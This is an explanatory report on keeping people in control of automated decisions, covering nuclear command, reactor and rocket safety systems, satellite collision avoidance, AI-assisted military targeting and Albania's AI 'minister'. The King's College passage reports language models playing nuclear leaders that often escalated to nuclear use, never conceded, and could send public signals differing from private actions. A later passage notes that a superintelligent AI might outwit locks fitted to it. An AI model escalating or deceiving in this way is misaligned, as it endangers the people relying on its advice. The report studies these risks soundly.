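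The resolution quotes a commitment by Britain and France to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends human involvement to the warnings and advice that reach a leader. Neither the Lima statement nor section 1638 clearly does that.

Governments made little progress in 2026 on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The draft had already lost its language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed, according to InDepthNews. On 4 December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over them. All nine nuclear-armed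 states boycotted that meeting (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026), so the appeal does not bind any of the governments it addresses.

### Would a leader give up the decision?

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Peter W. Singer (2026) argues that these promises were easy to make because leaders would never have considered the alternative. Politicians trust their own judgement too much to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. Voters would punish anyone who proposed it, and authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch.

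Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. In conventional war it helps them find moving targets and strike quickly, but nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Those requests were published, and a military might not publish requests for its most secret projects. A request for AI to improve missile warnings might also not have been counted as one about nuclear decisions. The study is decent evidence that China is not openly seeking AI to decide on a launch, but much weaker evidence about the rest of its nuclear system.

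Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is harder for Singer to explain. Soviet leaders built it because they feared being dead when the decision came, not because they doubted themselves. A leader may be too proud to delegate a first strike but still willing to arrange retaliation in advance.

An experiment at King's College London gives a different reason for caution. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear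 war. Random accidents sometimes made a move more aggressive than the one the model had chosen.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller weapons against military targets. The count seems to include some threats that rank higher on the scale, so actual strikes may have been a little rarer. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases an accident had escalated a lesser move. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

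The rules probably encouraged some of this. A side gained territory by acting more aggressively than its opponent, and enough territory won the game outright. No people played the same games, so the experiment cannot show that AI is more warlike than human leaders would be under those rules. However, Payne cites an earlier study in which language models behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

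Singer objects that such experiments assume a leader has already handed the decision to an AI or is asking one what to do, and he finds both very unlikely. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. The results matter more for advice, because a president's staff could test an AI adviser in calm conditions, find it restrained, and then get very different recommendations from it in a crisis with a deadline.

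### Less time and filtered warnings

A president can keep sole authority to use nuclear weapons while AI shapes the information and plans behind the decision. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, who quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), fears that faster operations will weaken human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them.

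In the second step of the launch procedure, officers compare satellite data with radar data. An AI system might combine both with intelligence reports and give the president a 97% probability of attack. A good system would recognise sunlight on clouds and prevent a repeat of the 1983 false alarm. But the president would no longer see when satellites showed missiles and radars did not, unless the display was designed to show such disagreements. She would keep what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but have less of the information that real authority requires. In the Modern War Institute essay, the computer scientist Herbert Lin points out that official promises to keep a human in the loop often leave unclear whether a person must also assess the warning.

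Time pressure makes this worse. According to Singer, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could reduce that to less than ten. Suppose detection, assessment and briefing take eight minutes, and sending the order takes four. A president with 20 minutes in total would have eight to think, but one with nine would have none. Automating the assessment is the obvious way to recover some time. In the World Economic Forum account, a nuclear security specialist at the think tank RAND warned that AI could also give leaders "itchier trigger fingers" by making them think they will lose if they hesitate.

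This pressure depends on how a country bases its weapons. If its submarines can survive a first strike, its leader can wait to see whether any warheads explode before deciding what to do. Better AI sensors might make submarines easier to find and remove that reassurance, although the Modern War Institute essay notes that AI could also help submarines hide. A government that wants to preserve the president's judgement might therefore do more by protecting its submarines than by making another promise about human control.

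### Why reactors shut themselves down

Nuclear power stations already let automatic systems shut down a reactor without human approval. Sensors constantly measure the reactor's power, temperature, pressure and coolant. If the readings cross set limits, the protection system drops or drives control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can also shut the reactor down themselves, but before restarting it they must find out what went wrong and get authorisation.

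A common design has four separate sets of sensors and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem. Suppose each set has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real fault. If the sets fail independently, two or more give a false alarm about 0.06% of the time. The system fails to act only when three or more sets miss a real fault, which happens about once in 250,000 faults. If all four share a defect, most of this protection disappears.

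Machines are allowed to shut down a reactor, but people must authorise its start. An unnecessary shutdown costs the owner some electricity sales, whereas a reactor that keeps running during a fault could contaminate a region. Engineers apply similar reasoning to rockets that destroy themselves when they stray off course. A nuclear launch also stops if a code is missing or a crew refuses, but governments are less comfortable with stopping by default in this case, because a country that might fail to retaliate could invite an attack. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to try to ensure that it would retaliate.

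People can also undo a correct automatic response. In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station shut down automatically and emergency pumps began to cool it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of water, and part of the core melted. The right to override a machine helps only if the operator understands what the machine is reacting to.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

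*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are one narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy, is harder to detect, and comes largely from organisations outside government. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because knowing that a nuclear policy succeeded for reasons that do not apply to AI can keep people from copying it.

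Sole authority and coded locks, known as permissive action links, may be an example of nuclear safeguards that would not transfer easily to AI. They restrain people who might steal or misuse a weapon, and the weapon itself cannot try to bypass its lock. The Modern War Institute essay contrasts this with a superintelligent AI, which might outwit the people who built it. Some researchers have proposed "permissive action links for AI", but such a lock would have to hold against the AI system it was fitted to.

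The comparison is even weaker as a forecast of what ordinary institutions will do. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only one has used them in war, twice, in August 1945. Commercial competition doesn't push a president to decide faster. Because the decision is so rare, governments can support it with trained crews, duplicate instruments and constant practice.

A benefits office might decide 10,000 claims a week. If it copied the missile bunkers and had two officers each spend half an hour on every claim, it would need about 270 full-time staff just for that work. That staffing need would give its managers a reason to automate that no nuclear commander has had.

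## Rocket launches and satellites

Unlike nuclear commanders, American launch ranges had a rapidly growing workload that gave them a reason to automate. *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026) reports that the two main ranges, in Florida and California, handled about 10 launches a year in the mid-2010s and more than 100 a year a decade later. During those years, they largely stopped relying on an officer to destroy a rocket that strayed off course and let a computer on the rocket do it. This makes spaceflight a less clear example of people keeping the power to decide. The ranges gave up the decision about each rocket, but people still write the rule that the computer applies, and a government is still responsible for the damage if the rule is wrong.

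### Why a government always answers

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. In practice, the company needs a licence, and the government can attach conditions to it.

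Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft, according to UNOOSA, the UN's space office. The victim does not have to prove that anyone made a mistake. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If a rocket carrying a satellite for the Japanese government took off from Florida and dropped a fuel tank on a Moroccan farm, Morocco could claim compensation from the United States or Japan without finding out whether an engineer, an officer or a computer was at fault.

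Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* lists only one formal claim under the treaty. Canada made it after Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, scattered radioactive debris across the country's north in 1978. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

The rule is weaker in orbit. If one satellite hits another, its launching state pays only if the collision was the state's own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". A computer is not a person, so the claimant would have to trace the collision to someone who, for example, set a threshold carelessly or ignored a warning. That would be hard, because states have never agreed on binding rules on which satellite must give way.

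Neither treaty requires a person to make any particular decision, so each government can automate as much as it likes, but it cannot escape a foreign victim's claim by blaming the software. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to do something similar for companies. A government that must pay for every injury its rockets cause abroad has a reason to consider those injuries when deciding whether a human check is worth the cost.

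### The officer and the destruct command

Rockets at American ranges carry a flight termination system, usually explosive charges that can break up the rocket before it reaches a populated area. According to DSIAC, a US defence information centre, the range safety officer on the ground sent the destroy command by hand until 2017. The officer tracked the rocket using radar and the data it sent back by radio, and had seconds to decide. Sending the command unnecessarily would destroy an expensive rocket and satellite, but sending it too late could kill people.

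An autonomous flight safety system moves the decision to destroy a rocket onto the rocket itself. Herman's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* describes a self-contained unit, separate from the computers that steer the rocket. It gets the rocket's position from satellite navigation receivers and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. More than one processor compares the position with limits that the range's safety analysts set before the flight. If the rocket breaks a limit, the unit can destroy it without human approval.

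Many of these limits concern the impact point, the spot where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped now. Analysts draw lines on a map that this point may not cross. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells them to allow for delays in the hardware, the software and the radio link, and for the time a safety officer takes to decide. If the impact point is moving towards a city at 2 kilometres a second, and the officer needs four seconds and the radio link one, the line must lie at least 10 kilometres short of the danger area. A computer on board that reacts in half a second needs only 1 kilometre. Leaving the decision to a person therefore requires a wider margin, so even if that person never makes a mistake, the range must destroy some rockets that might have recovered, or forbid some routes.

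The analysts also work out in advance how long a rocket may fly without valid tracking data before the system must end the flight. Under the guidance, an abort should never increase the risk, which could mean letting a faulty rocket fly past an island before destroying it.

The auto-destruct system first flew operationally on 19 February 2017, on a SpaceX Falcon 9 carrying supplies to the International Space Station. It had flown on several earlier launches as a backup to the established system, in what Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* calls a "shadow" mode. Shadow flights are a good way to catch false alarms, but they provide much less evidence about missed alarms because most rockets stay on course. Engineers have to test for missed alarms with simulated failures.

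### What drove the change

The old arrangement was expensive and slow because it needed radars, radio links with a clear line of sight, a trained crew, and downtime between launches to maintain the range's instruments. Defense Daily reports that the US Space Force credited the new system with making three Falcon 9 launches possible within 11 days in May and June 2021. The on-board unit also keeps working after the rocket passes over the horizon, and it can handle several boosters flying back to land at once, which would be a lot for one officer to watch.

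In November 2019, General John Raymond, who soon became the first head of the Space Force, ordered every company using the two ranges to switch by 1 October 2025. The government was now requiring companies to replace its own officer, not just allowing them to. Schill reports that United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, obtained waivers for a few launches after the deadline. Other parts of the military could not convert their test vehicles, so the Space Force will keep the ground-based system until October 2030 and save less money than it hoped until then.

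Schill, a Space Force officer who once commanded a launch squadron, considers the change crucial to the higher launch rate and concludes that it did not sacrifice public safety. He is not a neutral judge, and the launch rate also rose for other reasons, especially demand for satellite internet and the arrival of reusable rockets. Still, the episode fits part of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, because the person was taken out of the loop where launch volume created the most pressure. In Europe, Euronews' *Neutralisation protocol* (2026) describes a flight safety team that still tracks the Ariane 6 rocket in real time and can destroy it. Europe has probably kept people in this role partly because Ariane 6 flies only a few times a year, so a slow range delays few launches.

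### What stayed with people

The range's engineers still write the rules for each mission. Their chief engineer in 2017, quoted by Herman, said the system "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process". The old requirements for design, testing and reliability still applied. By mid-2021, the FAA had approved autonomous systems for three companies. People can also revise the limits. In November 2026, the FAA proposed changes to its flight abort limits (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Proposes Flight Abort and Reentry Changes to Part 450 Space Rules*).

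The decision to launch also remains with the operator, which holds the licence, although computers run the last minutes of most countdowns and can halt them. Under US regulations, the operator must verify before every flight that the rocket, the weather and everything else on an agreed list meet the launch criteria. It must also be able to return the rocket to a safe state if the countdown stops.

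Approval in advance can fail too. In April 2023 SpaceX's first full Starship rocket went out of control, and it tumbled for about 40 seconds after its destruct charges fired before it broke up. Months later, O'Callaghan (2023), in *Termination shock*, could find no official public account of exactly how the system should have worked or what went wrong. The delay is a reason to worry about certification, which people carried out, but not a reason to bring back the human officer, whose command would have set off the same charges.

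The human role grows again when astronauts are on board, because destroying the rocket automatically could kill them. An uncrewed rocket, like a reactor, has a state that is safe for the public, and engineers can design the system to go there when in doubt. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that systems for uncrewed rockets are generally designed to favour destruction, so that even a single unrecoverable error in the safety system may trigger it. On a crewed rocket, no single fault may destroy the vehicle. Designers must also consider a delay that lets the crew escape, and ways for people to command or override the system, though NASA does not require a human override in every case.

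### Satellites that dodge by themselves

Starlink, SpaceX's network of more than 10,000 internet satellites, made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between December 2025 and May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. Software starts each manoeuvre automatically (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its satellites move when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000.

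SpaceX could afford to have people approve the manoeuvres, since at ten minutes each the work would take about 36 full-time staff. But they would see only the same estimate the software uses, so they would rarely have anything to add. Petrov, by contrast, could ask whether separate instruments had seen the missiles.

The real judgement lies in the threshold. If a manoeuvre costs *m* in fuel and shortened satellite life, a collision costs *L*, and its probability is *p*, then moving is worthwhile when

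*pL* > *m*.

The threshold should therefore be roughly *m*/*L*. An operator that manoeuvres only when the risk reaches 1 in 10,000 behaves as though a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. SpaceX's threshold implies a ratio of about 3.3 million. The right ratio depends on how much an operator cares about debris that may hit other people's satellites for years, so it cannot be determined from orbital data.

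A threshold that is sensible for one manoeuvre may also be too loose for a whole fleet. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics whom Pultarova interviewed, estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, and expects Starlink to have made a million manoeuvres in total as early as June 2027. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres would be about 63%. His risk estimate looks high, because SpaceX's satellites manoeuvre even when the initial risk is below one in a million. If the remaining risk were 1 in 10 million, the chance would be about 10%, which is still high given how negligible each risk looks on its own. By 2030 Starlink may be making more than a million manoeuvres every year.

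Someone therefore has to approve the total as well as the threshold, and it isn't clear that anyone does now. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, told Pultarova that doubling the number of satellites at one altitude roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. He wants regulators to make companies forecast their manoeuvres before granting a licence. He also thinks many manoeuvres are unnecessary, because changes in the thin upper atmosphere make satellites' paths hard to predict. The trend in manoeuvres is also hard to read. De Selding, discussing an earlier count in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, pointed out that SpaceX had lowered its threshold, which raises the number of manoeuvres even if orbit is no more crowded.

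When both satellites can move, they might dodge into each other. SpaceX usually prevents this by moving its own satellite while the other keeps to its path. For satellites passing through Starlink's altitudes, SpaceX and the other operator typically agree to divide responsibility by time. The other operator is responsible while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX is responsible closer to the nearest approach. If the other operator does too little or nothing, the Starlink satellite can still move out of the way. The two operators don't have to confer at every encounter. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months.

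The software also needs other satellites' predicted paths. SpaceX complains that many operators do not publish them, that some published paths are physically implausible, and that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. SpaceX has an interest in stricter reporting rules for its rivals, though bad data would be a problem for any automatic system. Two Chinese satellites top SpaceX's list, with 1,809 and 1,740 manoeuvres. Bela reports in the *South China Morning Post* that both sides have complained about safety.

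### Approving a rule instead of a case

For both rockets and satellites, people approve a rule in advance and software applies it in seconds. This is delegation, but it may well give people better control over the outcome than they had when an officer at a console made the decision. Analysts can take their time, test the limits on simulated failures and have colleagues check the work, while nobody could check the officer's judgement this way in advance.

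Much of this advantage would disappear if the software no longer followed a fixed rule. A flight safety system compares the rocket's position with a line, so an analyst can work out beforehand what it will do at any point on the map. If a launch range replaced it with a neural network trained on past flights, analysts would have only its test results to go on when approving it, and they might not learn how it handles an unusual failure until one happened.

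Some decisions are also hard to write down as rules. Analysts can specify a flight corridor because they can measure everything that matters: the rocket's position and speed, where the debris would fall and how many people live there. Fair criminal sentences are harder to specify. Two burglars with the same record may deserve different punishments because one was 19 and acting under an older brother's threats. A legislature can add threats to the rule, but the next case will depend on something else. Mandatory minimum sentences are an attempt to approve punishments in advance, and some of the judges who impose them have called the results unjust. Launch ranges can test their rules with simulations that estimate whether debris would have hit a town, but no one can test a sentencing rule that way because people disagree about what makes a sentence fair.

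A housing benefit claim falls somewhere between the two. A program can apply the rate for people who live alone, but an office that also wants to automate deciding who lives alone will be tempted to rely on a count, such as the number of adults registered at the address. The software could then follow the approved rule exactly and still refuse the higher rate to a woman who lives alone, because her former lodger never updated his records.

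## Choosing targets in war

Armed forces in a conventional war must choose many targets quickly. They cannot rely on a fixed line on a map, as launch ranges did, because whether a building is a lawful target depends on who is using it at the time. The United States therefore still requires a person to approve targets, and it uses software to speed up the work before approval. In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, that software helped strike more than 1,000 targets, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The United States carried out more than 10,000 strikes in about four weeks.

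### From sensor to strike

Procedures vary with the command and the urgency, but a target usually passes through five steps:

1. Detection. Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages produce data, and analysts or software pick out possible targets, such as a missile launcher.
2. Nomination. An analyst proposes the target, giving its location and the reason for thinking it is military.
3. Review. Other analysts check the intelligence, specialists estimate how many civilians an attack might kill, and lawyers advise on whether it would be legal. Staff also consult a no-strike list of places such as schools and hospitals.
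4. Approval. A commander with the necessary authority decides whether to attack.
5. Strike. Staff assign an aircraft or missile, a crew carries out the attack, and analysts assess the damage.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, mostly handles the steps before the approval. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and trained software to recognise objects in drone video. Maven now combines data from many sensors on one digital map, flags possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US regional command was already using it by March 2026, when the Pentagon moved to give it stable long-term funding.

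*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East during the war: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper added that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also rejects the idea that the military has removed people from targeting. By these accounts, the United States consults AI but does not delegate to it. But if software cuts the first two steps to seconds, the reviewers and the commander become the slowest part of the process, and any pressure to go faster falls on them.

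### How much time a reviewer might have

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the following figures are only an illustration. They are for a hypothetical team that is split evenly between two 12-hour shifts and does nothing on duty but review targets.

| Team | 1,000 targets in a day | 10,000 targets in 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, as in the Maven demonstration | 14 minutes of work per target | 40 minutes |
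| 200 people | 2.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 2,000 people, as in 2003 | 24 hours | 67 hours |

Everyone who handles a target has to share that time. If two analysts, a lawyer and a commander each examine it, a 20-person team has time for about three and a half minutes apiece on the busiest day. A commander who had to approve all 1,000 targets personally would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, and hiring more analysts would not change that. A military can make more time for each approval by letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes, though they may have less experience and a narrower view of the war.

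The table probably exaggerates the rush on the first day. Planners usually choose fixed sites such as bases and radar stations before a war, and can review them for months. But a building on the list may change hands in the meantime, so more advance work leaves planners with more to recheck just before the attack, when time is shortest. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

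### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 120 children. The Associated Press report *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) attributes the attack to the United States and calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Bloomberg found that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The Trump administration had still not admitted responsibility in mid-October.

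The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). DeCamp writes that in October senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

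Most of what outsiders know about the cause therefore comes from leaks. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), by PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster with a stake in the matter, also cites officials involved in the investigation.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

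Amodei may well be right about the final decision, but that explains little about the failure. Suppose the target file still described the school as a barracks. An analyst could confirm that the coordinates matched the file, a lawyer could read that the building was military, and a commander could approve the strike, all relying on the same outdated entry. A recent satellite photograph might have saved the children, but more time reading the file would not have. Stanislav Petrov had a second source in 1983, because he could compare the satellite warning with radar.

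If outdated intelligence was the main cause, better software might have helped, for instance by blocking any target without a recent image. If officers ignored warnings because they trusted the system, the problem was automation bias, and faster software would probably make it worse. The unpublished findings could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

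Israel's war in Gaza produced more detailed testimony about what human checks can involve in practice. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about an AI system of that name. They said it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on how high a score the army required to mark someone.

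According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90% of them correct. After that, officers did not have to examine the data behind each name. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

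If the roughly 10% error rate in the army's sample held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Officers probably caught very few of these mistakes, because checking a target's sex reveals a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. A man with the same name as a militant, or one who had been given a militant's old phone, would pass this check. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 in under six hours.

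The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how common the 20-second review was. The two accounts are partly compatible, though, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure.

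### The American rule and what it leaves out

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) relates them to the usual phrases, such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, so the person is in the loop. A supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but an operator on the loop can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human action once someone has activated it.

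The directive requires senior officials to review and approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. As Lawfare points out, it does not ban any autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief. Officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

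The Arms Control Association notes that neither version of the directive defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some flexibility is sensible, because a ship defending itself against missiles needs faster decisions than an air force planning to bomb a city. But without a minimum, nobody can use the directive to show that 20 seconds is too short.

A bigger gap is that the directive covers weapons, while Maven only proposes targets and leaves the attack to something else. If software proposes 1,000 targets and an officer approves them all without reading them, the missiles still count as semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the targeting software as a weapon system. A House measure would bring AI used for targeting and planning under formal governance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for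 Targeting and Planning*.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules for autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the annual defence bill. The committee stressed human judgment and ultimate human responsibility, but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

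The Pentagon had already revised its separate targeting doctrine in April in a way that could allow more use of AI in choosing targets, according to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. People initiate actions under current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, according to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an account of Western reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. With that shift, the military would go from consulting AI to delegating decisions to it.

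A congressional watchdog found that the office promoting the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts (NPR, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The watchdog also surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Meanwhile, a new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to speed up the use of drones and robots, is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

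There is little public sign so far that the Pentagon tightened human review after Minab. This fits the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that competition weakens oversight, especially as the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is the greater risk. But the support is modest, because a military spokesperson said the doctrine came out of years of study, so it was probably not a response to the war, and commanders may have changed their checks without announcing it.

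### Who sets the limits

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The dispute went to court, and Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic", ABC 17 News reports.

Amodei argued that current AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The government's best argument is that it should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not a software company's chief executive, and because soldiers could die if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. Trump's June memorandum largely settles the question in the government's favour for future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable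 an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

This removes an outside check on the military without adding one inside it. But the outside check was limited. Anthropic objected to weapons that choose and attack targets without a person, but it still allowed Claude to help people who approve strikes. If a commander approved the attack on the school in Minab, Anthropic's limits would not have prevented it.

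### The talks at the United Nations

No treaty specifically restricts autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them for years in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its mandate was to agree on the elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty by the same date. In September 2025, 42 states said the group's draft was ready to use as a basis for negotiations. But the group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, and the United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

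Allies use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with Britain's "meaningful human control" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each phrase allows very different amounts of checking, so a treaty that adopted one would need to specify what information a person must see and how long they must have to question it. The treaty's scope would matter as much as its wording, because if it covered only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, an army could comply by having an officer approve each of a machine's proposals in 20 seconds.

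## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian government announced that an AI system called Diella would take charge of public procurement, the process by which a state buys goods and services from private companies. This was close to the reverse of the Pentagon's approach, in which the Pentagon says people make the final decisions while software does more and more of the work leading up to them. Fourteen months after the announcement, people were still making Albania's procurement decisions, and the government was only about to start building software that might help them.

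### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a chatbot that answered questions and guided people through e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). A later version had the voice and face of a woman in traditional dress. AKSHI runs the state's digital systems and, as Anliker reports, answers directly to the prime minister, Edi Rama.

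On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes him as saying it would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". A tender is a competition in which companies bid for a contract. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU has long pressed it to deal with corruption.

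Accounts differed from the start on how much the system would decide. Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* (2025) reported that it would award all public tenders. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a narrower plan, in which Diella would help with four tasks:

1. Drafting the terms of reference, which define what the government wants to buy.
2. Specifying which companies are eligible to bid.
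3. Setting the price limit.
4. Checking that the bidders' documents are complete and valid.

A human procurement expert would review Diella's recommendations, and choosing the winning bidder is not among its listed tasks. Rama said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, which would process data and give fast answers, according to Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption*. By that description, Albania planned to consult an AI system, although much of the world read that it had put one in charge.

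### Who answers for Diella

Diella probably never legally became a minister. Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Diella was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet on 15 September. Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". CP24 (2025) reports that Begaj had already avoided calling the role a ministerial post when journalists asked whether it broke the constitution.

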